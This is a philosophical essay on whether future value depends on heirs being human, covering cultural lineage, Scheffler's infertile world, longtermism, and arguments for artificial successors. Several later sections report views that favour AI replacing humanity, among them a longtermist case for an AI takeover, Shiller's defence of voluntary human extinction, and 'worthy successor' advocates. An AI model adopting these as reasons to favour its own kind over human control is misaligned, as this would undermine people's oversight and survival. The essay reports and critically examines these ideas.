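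Carlsmith is more interested in the argument about future humans. He thinks that if human values would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, anyone who wants the future to have value has reason to control it *more*, including its humans. Hanson answers that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. But nearly anyone who exists is glad that nobody arranged for someone with different values to exist instead, and this would be true even of beings devoted to maximising suffering. Carlsmith asks whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't make us more like them. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if we could persuade him that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't rely on this, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He has to say that our values would horrify the Greeks even on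 reflection and that they should still have left us alone.

Carlsmith admits he is still uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, and he thinks those who want to control the values of AIs should feel the same discomfort. One commenter on his essay thinks he overlooks part of Hanson's complaint, that people worried about AI treat AIs as a single bloc. Clever people don't band together against everyone else, and AIs may not either. Future conflicts could have humans and AIs on both sides.

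Carlsmith's reply works well for people who fear what AIs would do, but less well for someone like Nina Panickssery, who would prefer humans even to harmless AIs and readily admits to favouring her own group. Hanson is badly placed to condemn her for this, because he also asks us to favour descendants over rivals and never claims that the rivals are worse. Both are partial, but they disagree about whether genes or culture should determine who belongs to the favoured group.

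### AIs as children

Richard Sutton reaches a similar view by comparing AI to a child. According to Taproot Edmonton's *The Pulse* (2023), he said that AI might teach us something fundamental, just as we expect our children to, and suggested that fears of human extinction were unfounded. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he talks about not wanting a button to turn a child off and says he doesn't think "there's anything sacred about human DNA". In the same essay, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes an idea he has heard from AI researchers, that becoming a parent makes people too attached to their own species. It would be awkward to hold this view along with Sutton's, because that would mean asking us to feel like parents towards AI while treating parenthood as a source of bias.

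Sutton explained his view at more length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that living things are replicators. We can make other intelligent beings by having children, but we don't understand how their intelligence works. AIs are designed, so people can understand and change them, and they will be able to design other AIs. He regards this as one of the four great stages of the universe. He said that whether AIs are part of humanity is "our choice." We can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they are not us and be horrified.

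This is quite different from Hanson's claim that AIs are literally our descendants. If seeing AIs as offspring is a choice, someone who declines to do so has made no mistake. Sutton could point out that adoption is a choice too, and that the tie it creates is as binding as any. But adoptive parents take on a particular child and bring her up, and simply deciding to be proud of a machine creates no such tie.

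Patel replied that counting AIs as part of humanity wouldn't make him comfortable about handing over power, since the Nazis were human as well. Extending the comparison with children, he said that good parents don't plan their son's presidency but do try to raise him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but he didn't think that should stop us from raising children well. Sutton then suggested that we should also want any change to be voluntary. Patel's argument is stronger. Parents may not want an off switch for their children, but they still try to shape their children's characters, so the comparison supports careful upbringing at least as much as it supports giving up control.

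Sutton's own research weakens the comparison. In a 2026 lecture, he said he wants to design a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience (The Tech, 2026). In *The future of AI*, he likewise predicts that learning from experience will replace today's learning from human data. On Hanson's criteria, these minds would be much poorer heirs than current systems, because they would start with almost none of our culture. Sutton might answer that newborns haven't learned any of our culture either, but a baby is born with human emotions and needs, and then spends years among people who teach it how they live.

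### Who "we" are

Discussions of human extinction raise the same problem, since they have to specify who would need to disappear. The philosophers Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves both address this. Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, and Greaves doesn't think our evolving into a distinct species would in itself be a cause for concern. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out how hard it is to find a meaning of "us" broad enough to include our altered descendants and narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI.

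He considers a property he calls H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*, so a purely silicon mind cannot have it. The relation can be partly cultural, so a new species would qualify if it descended from us and could still appreciate and develop our works. Whether the people of Future A have H depends on how much culture the relation requires.

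Whether H is what matters depends on what we are. Animalists think that each of us is a human organism, so a silicon mind could never be one of us. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which continues through things like memories, intentions and character. To compare the two views, Sauchelli imagines an environment so degraded that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with machinery. Animalists would have to call this our extinction even if the procedure worked perfectly. He suspects that many people who worry about existential risks would disagree, and the psychological approach suits them better.

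Artificial minds might then also qualify. If minds like ours require living tissue, silicon ones are still excluded. But functionalists think that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of. If they are right, an AI with the relevant mental states could be one of us. Sauchelli doubts this because he isn't convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible in digital form. He adds that AIs might deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity, as some animals do.

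Even the functionalist version gives little support to Hanson, because it does not mention descent. It would include an alien in Future C whose mind worked enough like ours but exclude an AI that we had built if it thought quite differently. Sauchelli also criticises the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who includes human bodies in her definition of humanity because it may matter to us that such bodies continue. He argues that we need a good reason why this bodily kinship *should* matter before it can guide our choices. Hanson likewise needs to explain why cultural kinship should matter.

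### Which heir continues the line

Even if a lineage can run through culture or mental traits, we would still have to decide which later beings continue it. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, offers a mathematical way to describe this problem. The main examples are AI systems that engineers retrain or copy, but the framework also applies to institutions and living things.

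Suppose a system has a trait *t*, such as honesty, and then changes, for example through further training. *F*(*t*) is the set of traits in the changed system that could count as continuing *t*. After a second change, the set becomes *G*(*F*(*t*)), which contains every trait that could count as continuing a member of *F*(*t*). Shkrob calls the trait *preserved* if the set has exactly one member at every stage, *diluted* if it is never empty but has several members at some stage, and *dead* if it is ever empty. A dead trait stays dead because no trait remains for later ones to continue.

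Suppose an engineer makes two copies of a system, and swapping them would change nothing in the description of their structure. Any rule based only on that structure must treat the copies alike, so both continue the original or neither does. To pick one, we need something from outside the structure, such as a contract that names the first copy as the heir. Shkrob therefore distinguishes the descendants that are *compatible* with the original from those we *recognise* as continuing it. Hanson's list of inherited traits is evidence of compatibility, but he treats it as though it also settled recognition.

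The proof covers only exact symmetry, and our grandchildren clearly differ from our computers. A rule could easily distinguish them, for instance by DNA. But someone would have to choose that rule over one based on culture, and the mathematics does not determine which to choose.

An upload, meaning a computer copy of a particular person's mind, would be the artificial mind most closely connected to someone now alive. If functionalists are right, that person's memories, plans and character would continue in it, along with the culture they had absorbed. It would have no working human body, but it might well have parents and grandchildren who recognised it. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley host who said his guests belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload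 their consciousness instead. This confuses survival with reproduction. A successful upload of a woman would be the woman herself, or a copy of her, not her daughter. If someone ran two identical uploads, nothing in their structure would make just one of them her.

A model trained on human text has no genetic tie to us and doesn't continue any one person's mind. Its inheritance is cultural and extremely broad, since it learns from far more writers than any human could read. But it learns from a written record, so it could learn to write about grief without ever grieving, and it is unclear whether it would inherit the love and laughter on Hanson's list as feelings or only as ways of talking. It also inherits everyone's contributions mixed together. Shkrob's categories don't account well for this mixing, because when two traditions merge, each counts as preserved even though the difference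 between them has been lost.

A mind designed from scratch would have neither our genes nor, at first, our culture. Its connection to us would be that we made it, using our science. If it grew up among people, it could pick up much of their culture, as children do, but if its makers sent it straight to another star, it might never learn any. It would then differ from the minds in Future C only in who had built it. Someone who preferred it for that reason would be valuing the fact that humans made it, since it would have inherited almost nothing from them.

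## Valuing descendants for their art and culture

A mind that developed without human influence might still make something like music. Some people would be glad to hear of it, while others would feel that nothing of ours had survived. Both groups could say they value our successors for their art, but only the second cares whether that art continues ours.

Some people may value art in our descendants because it is good for those who make and enjoy it, so that successors with art would live better than successors without it. Others may treat art as a sign, because beings who sing and paint probably have the kind of mind that matters morally. Still others want our own traditions to continue and would not accept somebody else's in exchange. If a distant civilisation had splendid music that owed nothing to ours, the music would enrich its members' lives and suggest that they had rich minds, but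 it would not continue the traditions of Bach or the blues. A machine that went on playing Bach on an empty Earth would continue his tradition in a sense, but nobody would benefit, and we could infer little about the machine's mind.

### Art as a good and art as a sign

Art is one of the main differences between the two futures that Scott Alexander describes in *Should The Future Be Human?*. In the optimistic one, AIs resemble the friendlier robots of science fiction. They live peacefully with humans, some of whom merge with them, and the machines and cyborgs eventually settle the galaxy. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they preferred sexbots to real relationships. The new civilisation remembers us fondly and has political squabbles, monuments to the great robots of the past and art that we could understand no better than a caveman could understand James Joyce's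 *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic future, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, including every record of human history. The machine isn't conscious, makes no art and studies physics only to make paperclips more efficiently.

The robots' fond memories connect them to us a little, but Alexander would apparently be content with art that did not continue ours. The pessimistic story is less useful for judging how much art matters to us, because everything in it goes wrong at once. A more useful case is one of conscious beings who have harmed nobody and live contentedly, but never make or enjoy art. A hedonist will think they lack nothing, as long as they are as happy as they would be with art. An objective list theorist may think they lack one good, though enough friendship and understanding could make up for it. So if art matters only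 as a good in our successors' lives, their lives could go just as well without it.

Alexander isn't sure that artificial successors would meet his other conditions, consciousness and individuality. He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would have to be conscious, but he fears that only a few ways of processing information produce consciousness. Millions of copies of a language model can run at once, but many of them working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. A mind with almost any goal would do some science, since even making paperclips requires physics. Most goals don't require art, so a mind that made it would probably be doing some things for their own sake.

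However, art is now much weaker evidence of consciousness than it was when only humans made it. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) describe Ai-Da, a robot painter with human features that draws what the camera in its eye records. They also describe a test for machine consciousness that the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner devised. The tester asks a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, and may look for customs such as commemorating the dead. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training restricted them, and that we would still wonder whether a machine that passed felt anything.

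A system that has learned from millions of human poems will write poems whether or not it has feelings. The more a successor's art owes to ours, the less we can learn from it about the successor's mind. Richard Sutton wants to build minds that would start with almost none of our culture. If they began to sing without prompting, their songs would be much better evidence about their minds, but they would also have the weakest claim to be continuing our traditions. A lack of art would be little evidence that a successor isn't conscious, since dogs are conscious and make no art.

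### Whether art would survive competition

Alexander says art may come mostly from a drive to show off, which minds with a different sense of individuality might not have. He also thinks music may be a spandrel, the biologists' word for a feature that arose as a side effect of other features and not because it was useful. In either case, ruthlessly optimising AIs for some other goal could remove art or music.

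The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this worry at more length in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He suggested that dancing, humour, literature and many other things we enjoy may have evolved partly as displays that are hard to fake. Dancing all night is a sign of health, for example, and making people laugh is a sign of intelligence. These displays are convincing because they take time and effort. But future minds might find easier ways to prove their abilities, such as letting others inspect them, which would put those who kept dancing at a disadvantage. If minds could copy themselves, the ones who did nothing but work might soon outnumber the rest. Bostrom also imagined uploads handing more and more of their thinking to efficient standard components, until nobody conscious remained. He thought preventing such outcomes might take a world order able to coordinate everyone's behaviour.

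Even a small disadvantage in copying would eventually leave minds with art far outnumbered. Suppose that two groups of minds, one with art and one without, start at the same size, and that the group without art grows by 0.1 per cent more in each generation. After 7,000 generations, it will be about a thousand times as large as the other. That would take humans well over a hundred thousand years, but minds that copied themselves every hour would need less than ten months.

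The calculation assumes that nothing limits growth and that art has drawbacks but no benefits. Minds that could not inspect one another would still need signals that are hard to fake, and art might help them win allies. Humans may have needed a drive to show off in order to acquire art, but a model that learns from human works picks up poetry by imitation, so it would start with some even if competition could later remove it.

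Art such as music is worth no less if it began as a side effect. But we can't assume that successors will make art just because they are clever. Alexander also doubts that people who merge with machines will carry our culture forward. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone. Today the grandmaster adds nothing, and Alexander expects cyborgs to lose their advantage in the same way.

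### Scheffler's infertile world

People who want our traditions to continue can draw on an argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he argues that much of what we do depends on people who will live after us. By "afterlife" he means only that others will go on living after we die.

Suppose you will live a normal life span, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks that few of us would be indifferent, or would start by weighing the end of all joy against the end of all cruelty. He sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. But the collision would also kill everyone you love, and horror at their deaths might explain the whole reaction.

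He therefore turns to *The Children of Men*, a 1992 novel by P. D. James, in which humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but no one will be left after the last generation has lived out its natural span. James describes a world that has sunk into apathy. Even sex loses its appeal, and the British government opens porn shops to keep up people's interest in case fertility returns. Her narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but they rarely give him pleasure.

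Scheffler does not insist on these details and needs only to assume that people in such a world would lose confidence in much of what they do. Cancer researchers might find a cure when there was hardly anyone left to treat. Novelists and scholars write for readers, who would soon be gone. People who keep up a tradition would know it would soon end whatever they did. Scheffler thinks that even reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding. We see such pleasures as part of a good human life, and we may tacitly think of a human life as belonging to a chain of generations.

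Yet very little has changed for the people already alive. Everyone now living in our world will also die before long, and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that no one new is born. The people who would have been born can't be our friends, and they needn't be our relatives. For example, a childless researcher who would lose heart in the infertile world needs future patients, whoever their parents are. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the future existence of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

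The despair might be selfish, since the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. He replies convincingly that thoughtfully programmed robot carers would not make them calm about the end of humanity. People might also despair only because they had expected humanity to go on, but he thinks that a generation who had always known they were the last would lack confidence from the start. This claim is harder to judge, because people can get used to a great deal if they have never known anything else.

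Avram Hiller objects in *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) that people in the infertility scenario face both their own deaths and the end of humanity, so the scenario cannot show which loss we mind more. They might find the two together unbearable even if their own deaths were the greater loss. To compare the losses, we would need to imagine a world in which everyone now alive went on living but no one else was born. This is a good objection to Scheffler's claim about what matters more to us, but it doesn't undermine his claim that we depend on future strangers.

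Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, accepts Scheffler's conclusion but thinks it rests on our attachment to humanity rather than our contribution to its future. This would explain why someone with no long-term projects could still be appalled by the infertile world. It also brings Scheffler's position closer to the loyalty to humans that Bernard Williams defended.

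Scheffler's argument is about how people would feel, and their feelings might be mistaken. He imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. Most of us would think the drug much worse than a real future, which suggests that we think the value of our activities depends on actual future people. Scheffler is unsure whether intellectual work, such as research on Bulgarian military history, would really lose its value. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and he expects friendship to keep much of its importance.

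The future people in all these examples are human. In a note, Scheffler asks what would happen if humans were about to disappear and a new species of nonhuman person suddenly appeared. He thinks most of us hope that our values will survive but also want *humans* to survive, even though we know that their cultures will change in ways we would not welcome. If only our values and traditions mattered, nonhuman persons who shared them "might do just as well", and humans without them would be no help. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would make the future seem "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

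How much consolation posthumans could offer probably depends on the project. A mathematician needs successors who can follow a proof, and artificial minds may do that better than humans. A choir needs singers who care about singing. Cancer research would lose its purpose if posthumans couldn't get cancer, but nobody would think that a tragedy. The artificial minds of Future B would rescue most artistic projects, while the people of Future A, who are our genetic descendants but make nothing we would recognise as art, would rescue few.

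### Unfinished business

People can also value a culture for what it has yet to achieve. Bennett (1978) argues in *On maximizing happiness* that when it is wrong to create a miserable person, it is wrong because of the real misery that follows. On his view, the happiness that merely possible people would have gives us no reason to create them. Knutzen (2023) explains in *Unfinished Business* that Bennett nevertheless wanted humanity to continue. Bennett felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were still incomplete. He regarded this as a personal preference rather than a principle that others had to accept.

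Knutzen thinks there may be real reasons behind the preference. He contrasts Bennett's thought, which is about progress, with Scheffler's position, which emphasises preserving what we already value. If only preservation mattered, nothing would be lost if our culture stood still for ever. Knutzen compares humanity's endeavours to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share the victory although they never see the finish. His main example is science, which can get closer with each generation to a clear goal, the systematic understanding of nature.

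Art is a worse example than science. Knutzen assumes that art has no clear goal, and he repeats the story that Picasso, after visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." A cathedral can be unfinished, but it is hard to see what finishing architecture would mean. So someone who cares about both art and science may want art to continue and science to succeed. Masny notes that, on Knutzen's account, the reason based on science would no longer apply if we completed science, and would never have applied if humanity had not taken science up.

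If progress in science is what matters, brilliant artificial scientists who took over our research could be excellent heirs. The minds in Future C might instead have worked out physics for themselves long ago, in which case they would have the same understanding but humanity would have contributed nothing to it. It is not obvious how much we should mind this. Knutzen himself says it would be strangely narcissistic to care mainly about our own contribution, and that we can find great achievements important regardless of who helped bring them about.

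### Communities of shared values

Cultures change, so anyone who bases concern for posterity on shared values has to decide what we owe to people who no longer share them. In "Obligations to Future Generations" (1972), the philosopher Martin Golding argued that we have obligations only to members of our moral community. Future people can't make agreements with us or do us favours, so they belong to that community only if our idea of a good life is relevant to theirs. We can be fairly confident of this for our grandchildren. We know much less about how people will live in a thousand years or what they will want, and Golding thought our obligations become more doubtful the more remote the generation. He suggested that if we have an obligation to very distant generations, it may be *not* to plan for them.

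The political theorist Avner de-Shalit developed a related view in *Why Posterity Matters* (1995). He thinks a community can extend across generations as long as its members have similar enough moral outlooks and take part in the same cultural life. People still argue with Plato, for example, and future people may argue with us. As values diverge, the community fades, and obligations of justice fade with it. But de-Shalit thinks we still owe ordinary humanity even to people in the remote future, so we should not leave them waste that will poison them.

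Golding and de-Shalit were writing about human posterity, but neither account depends on genetic descent. On both views, differences in values weaken our obligations, and time matters mostly because it brings such differences. An artificial mind that joined in our arguments next year and shared our ideals might therefore have a stronger claim on us than a human in 3026 who found those ideals absurd.

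Moral progress is a problem for this approach, which seems to imply that a slave-owning society would owe less to descendants who had abolished slavery, because they would have rejected its values. De-Shalit can reply that members of a community may disagree about its values, so descendants who abolished slavery after a long argument would still belong to it. This is a good reply, but it makes membership depend less on agreement than on taking part in the same argument. The people of Future A might then count as members if their ancestors had argued themselves out of caring about art, but not if engineers had removed their taste for it.

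### Heirs who feel nothing and heirs who suffer

Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors as a fallback in case climate change or incurable viruses make human extinction unavoidable. They think humans collectively have intrinsic value as conscious and rational beings, and that we should save as much of that value as we can. They consider conscious successors the best option but out of reach for now, so they suggest humanoid robots that would observe particular people and learn to reproduce their knowledge, tastes and affections. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a mother plans to have a robot companion take the place of her seriously ill daughter.

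There would not be enough robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça mention writers and other artists as candidates because they can express a wide range of feelings. Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm select the people and traits, since they doubt that voters could agree, and they would filter out antisocial tendencies. Even if the robots felt nothing, they could keep acquiring knowledge and treating each other well, and might one day restart conscious life from chemicals. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore conclude that only part of the world's value would be lost.

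It is strange to choose a novelist for her richness of feeling and then copy her into a machine that feels nothing. The filter might also weaken the robots' grasp of the culture they were supposed to preserve, since minds that had never felt envy or rage might understand little of *Othello*.

Alexandre Erler, in his reply *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, accepts that some insurance against extinction is reasonable, though we might do better to spend the effort on preventing it. His main doubt is whether the insurance would save much of value. He thinks few of us would choose to extend our lives by many years if we had to spend those years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or finished an ambitious novel. We would be unaware of doing so, and no conscious being would ever read the book. He also imagines a world full of unconscious systems like AlphaZero,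 DeepMind's game-playing program, which keep advancing science and culture with nobody to notice. He doubts that such a world would contain much value, and he thinks the case for artificial successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

The detail about the readers matters because we might well be glad to finish a novel in our sleep if other people could enjoy it. Likewise, we might be glad for the robots to pass on our music if we hoped they would restart conscious life, since someone could then hear it. But a vault of scores and recordings could also keep our music for future listeners, and we don't think of a vault as our successor.

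Knutzen considers a similar objection to his own view and has some sympathy with it. The objection is that cultural progress without any gain in welfare would be like a pointless chain of lights. He replies that calling such progress pointless assumes that only welfare matters, which is the claim in dispute. He adds that culture, unlike the lights, gives meaning to the lives of those who take part in it. This is a fair defence of human science, which could be meaningful even if it made nobody better off, but it is a much weaker defence of a civilisation of machines for whom taking part would mean nothing.

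Scheffler's account of valuing gives defenders of tradition a better way to exclude unconscious heirs. Scheffler thinks that to value something is partly to be disposed to feel emotions about it, such as grief at its loss. If so, machines that felt nothing could keep up our practices without sharing our values, for example by performing a requiem perfectly without being able to mourn.

This answer does not exclude heirs who suffer, because they could share our values completely. Suppose that the minds in Future B played our music as beautifully as ever but hated every hour of it, so that their welfare level was −50 instead of 50. People can continue a culture that makes them miserable, although a defender of tradition might say that those who hate music are not really continuing it. Many Chinese families, for example, kept binding their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years despite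 the pain it caused the girls.

It is more plausible that continuing our culture has value only if those who continue it have lives worth living. Someone who holds this view can welcome Future B as first described and reject the miserable version, but has to admit that the value of the art depends on the welfare of the artists. Bennett could also reject the miserable version while wanting the human story to go on. He gave no weight to the happiness of possible people, but he thought that the misery of anyone we actually create counts against creating them.

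## Valuing descendants only for the goods they realise

Unlike Bennett, some philosophers care only about how well future lives go, not whose story those lives continue. On this impartial view, equal interests count equally, no matter who has them or when. A friendship or a discovery is therefore worth as much in a stranger's life as in a grandchild's, and as much in a million years as tomorrow.

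### Whose good it is, and when

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave this view its classic statement in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. Williams later denied that the universe has a point of view, but the argument doesn't need one. If toothache is bad because of how it feels, it is just as bad in anyone who feels it. Sidgwick also thought that when people live doesn't change what their happiness is worth, although we know less about how our actions will affect later people.

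He did not conclude that parents should stop favouring their children, since people usually do more good by looking after those they know well. But this defence of partiality doesn't extend to distant descendants, because nobody alive today is better placed to help their own descendants in 3026 than to help anyone else's.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It would be a poor excuse to say that the child did not exist when the glass was left. Parfit considered several reasons for caring less about later effects, such as that they are less certain or that later people may be richer. He thought these were sometimes good reasons, but that none was a reason to care less about effects just because they come later. Separately, he was readier to allow caring somewhat less about people who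 are less closely related to us.

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener imagines that the universe will freeze for a thousand years at midnight without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday were tomorrow, you would still have just as much reason to buy a present today.

Pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later, also has odd implications over long periods. Suppose, as Riedener does, that goods in any year are 99.99 per cent as important as goods a year earlier. Someone in 3026 would count for about 90 per cent as much as one of us. But our interests would be more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people in a million years, which is hard to believe if they can suffer as we do.

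### The standard longtermist argument

Impartiality about time is one of four premises in what Riedener describes as the standard argument for longtermism:

1. The long-term future could contain an enormous number of people, say a septillion (10²⁴).
2. Far-future people should matter to us just as much as our contemporaries do.
3. We can affect whether those people exist and how well they live, if only by changing the probabilities slightly.
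4. When we can expect to affect billions or quadrillions of people, our reasons to do so outweigh almost everything else, including promises, loyalty to friends and even the duty not to harm.

A one in a billion chance of affecting 10²⁴ people means affecting 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) in expectation, so what we ought to do nearly always depends on the very long run. In Riedener's example, the United States can spend money on helping Ukraine or on making AI safer, and the interests of 43 million Ukrainians hardly affect which it should choose.

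The argument applies to anyone who gives real weight to total expected welfare, not only to utilitarians. Critics can deny the premise that we have strong reasons to bring people into existence, or the premise that we should act on such tiny probabilities. Riedener grants both premises but rejects equal concern for far-future people, arguing that it would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful.

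He also notes that the "people" in the argument needn't be human, which matters a great deal when the threat to humanity is AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxy empty. But unaligned AIs (systems that do not share human preferences) would probably build their own civilisation, as *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out in discussing what utilitarians should think about AI risk.

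If the AIs' civilisation would be a quarter as good as ours, preventing the takeover would save three quarters of the long-run value that preventing the asteroid would. If the two would be equally good, it would save the people alive at the time but no long-run value. If the AIs' civilisation would be twice as good, the longtermist argument would favour the takeover. The fourth premise makes this worse by allowing future benefits to outweigh the duty not to harm. With a different forecast, the argument that makes human extinction look like the greatest of catastrophes could therefore become an argument for it.

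### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller reaches a similar conclusion without relying on tiny probabilities or a duty to create as many people as possible. His argument runs as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
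2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. When we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Human lives fall well short of the best possible. Artificial lives could come much closer, and would make better use of the same land, energy and materials.
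5. So once we can make such beings, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller takes the claims about technology largely for granted and defends the moral principle in step 3. He starts from the more familiar idea that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by ruining the climate. Climate policy influences who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from a bad policy may owe their existence to it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. The wrong must lie in creating a worse-off population when we could have created a better-off one. If so, we seem to commit the same wrong by continuing to have human children when artificial ones would live much better.

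Someone might reply that ruining the future is worse than failing to improve it. Shiller doubts that we can separate the two when our choices determine who will live, because history may have no default course. This is one of the weaker parts of his argument, since we can predict fairly well that humans will go on having human children if nobody builds artificial heirs. He adds, more convincingly, that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects on the future, so we could hardly do anything if only the bad effects counted.

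Shiller compares his principle to one Savulescu has defended, that couples should choose, of the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu's later papers with Pugh and Kahane leave some room for partiality to humanity, so he need not fully agree with Shiller.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last until no humans are left. People who wanted children might keep the right to have them. He claims that dying out would be good and decent, but not that humanity has an obligation to do it.

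He considers the objection that imperfection gives our lives depth, since an achievement means little if nothing could have gone wrong. He replies that we could give artificial minds whatever imperfections would benefit them, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans already had the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate solvency later. He tells those who would rather improve humans that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that evolved for other purposes. If humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, he says, a few small communities would be enough.

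The condition that we sacrifice little is harder to meet than Shiller admits. He thinks our attachment to our species has no weighty justification, but people can suffer from losing things they had no good reason to love. He expects artificial progeny to keep the last humans company. Judging by Scheffler's infertile world, this might help, since a novelist would still have readers, but it would help much less if people wanted those readers to be human.

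Shiller says sceptics may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was genuine. That doubt is a strong reason to wait, since extinction is irreversible. If civilisation could last a billion years, a thousand years spent finding out whether the machines were conscious would be only a millionth of that time.

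### Minds that get more from less

Shiller expects artificial lives to be better than ours and to need fewer resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) try to show how large the difference could be. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it.

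Some of the possible advantages don't depend on any theory of well-being. Software is quick to copy, and digital minds would not need food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, but faster minds would need more hardware. Speed would therefore mostly let one individual use more resources, without much reducing the resources needed for each year of experience.

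These figures change our comparison of the three futures, which assumed equal populations. If we instead gave A and C equal energy, and the altered humans in A needed as much energy to stay alive as we do, C's lead would grow from a factor of 2 to 240. Anyone who defended A by giving extra weight to the welfare of our own descendants would need to increase that weight accordingly.

Other advantages depend on what well-being is. If hedonism is true, digital minds could be better off than us because they could feel pleasures beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could make digital minds' pleasures as intense as the worst pains. If well-being consists in getting what one wants,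 engineers could design minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. If an objective list theory is true, digital minds could be better off by having deeper friendships over far longer lives, pursuing more elaborate projects without losing interest, and never doing anything wrong.

The review *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways digital minds could outweigh us. One being might gain more than any human could, or a great many ordinary beings might gain more in total. Rapid copying produces only the second kind of gain. Total utilitarians will not care about the difference, but others should. Giving up a meal for one creature that would enjoy it a million times more is different from giving it up so that a million creatures can each enjoy a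 crumb.

Once super-beneficiaries existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and let humanity perish if we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom instead prefer a compromise that leaves humans a share. They also report Nicholas Agar's argument that we have reason not to create beings with such strong claims on us.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants us to create them anyway. His "worthy successor" would be so capable and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has discussed the idea with dozens of guests in an interview series. In The Trajectory's interview *Terrence Deacon*, the anthropologist calls current AI a "deep fake of intelligence".

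In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella said Carson was brave to come, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

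Faggella's own argument is close to a pure goods view. He called consciousness a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and produce kinds of bliss and value we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Musk had used nearly the same image when arguing against Page.

Some other successionists value things besides the goods that descendants realise. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. This argument from cultural lineage would be irrelevant to someone who cared only about the goods. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But an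 intelligent system might be miserable or feel nothing at all, so more intelligence does not necessarily mean more welfare.

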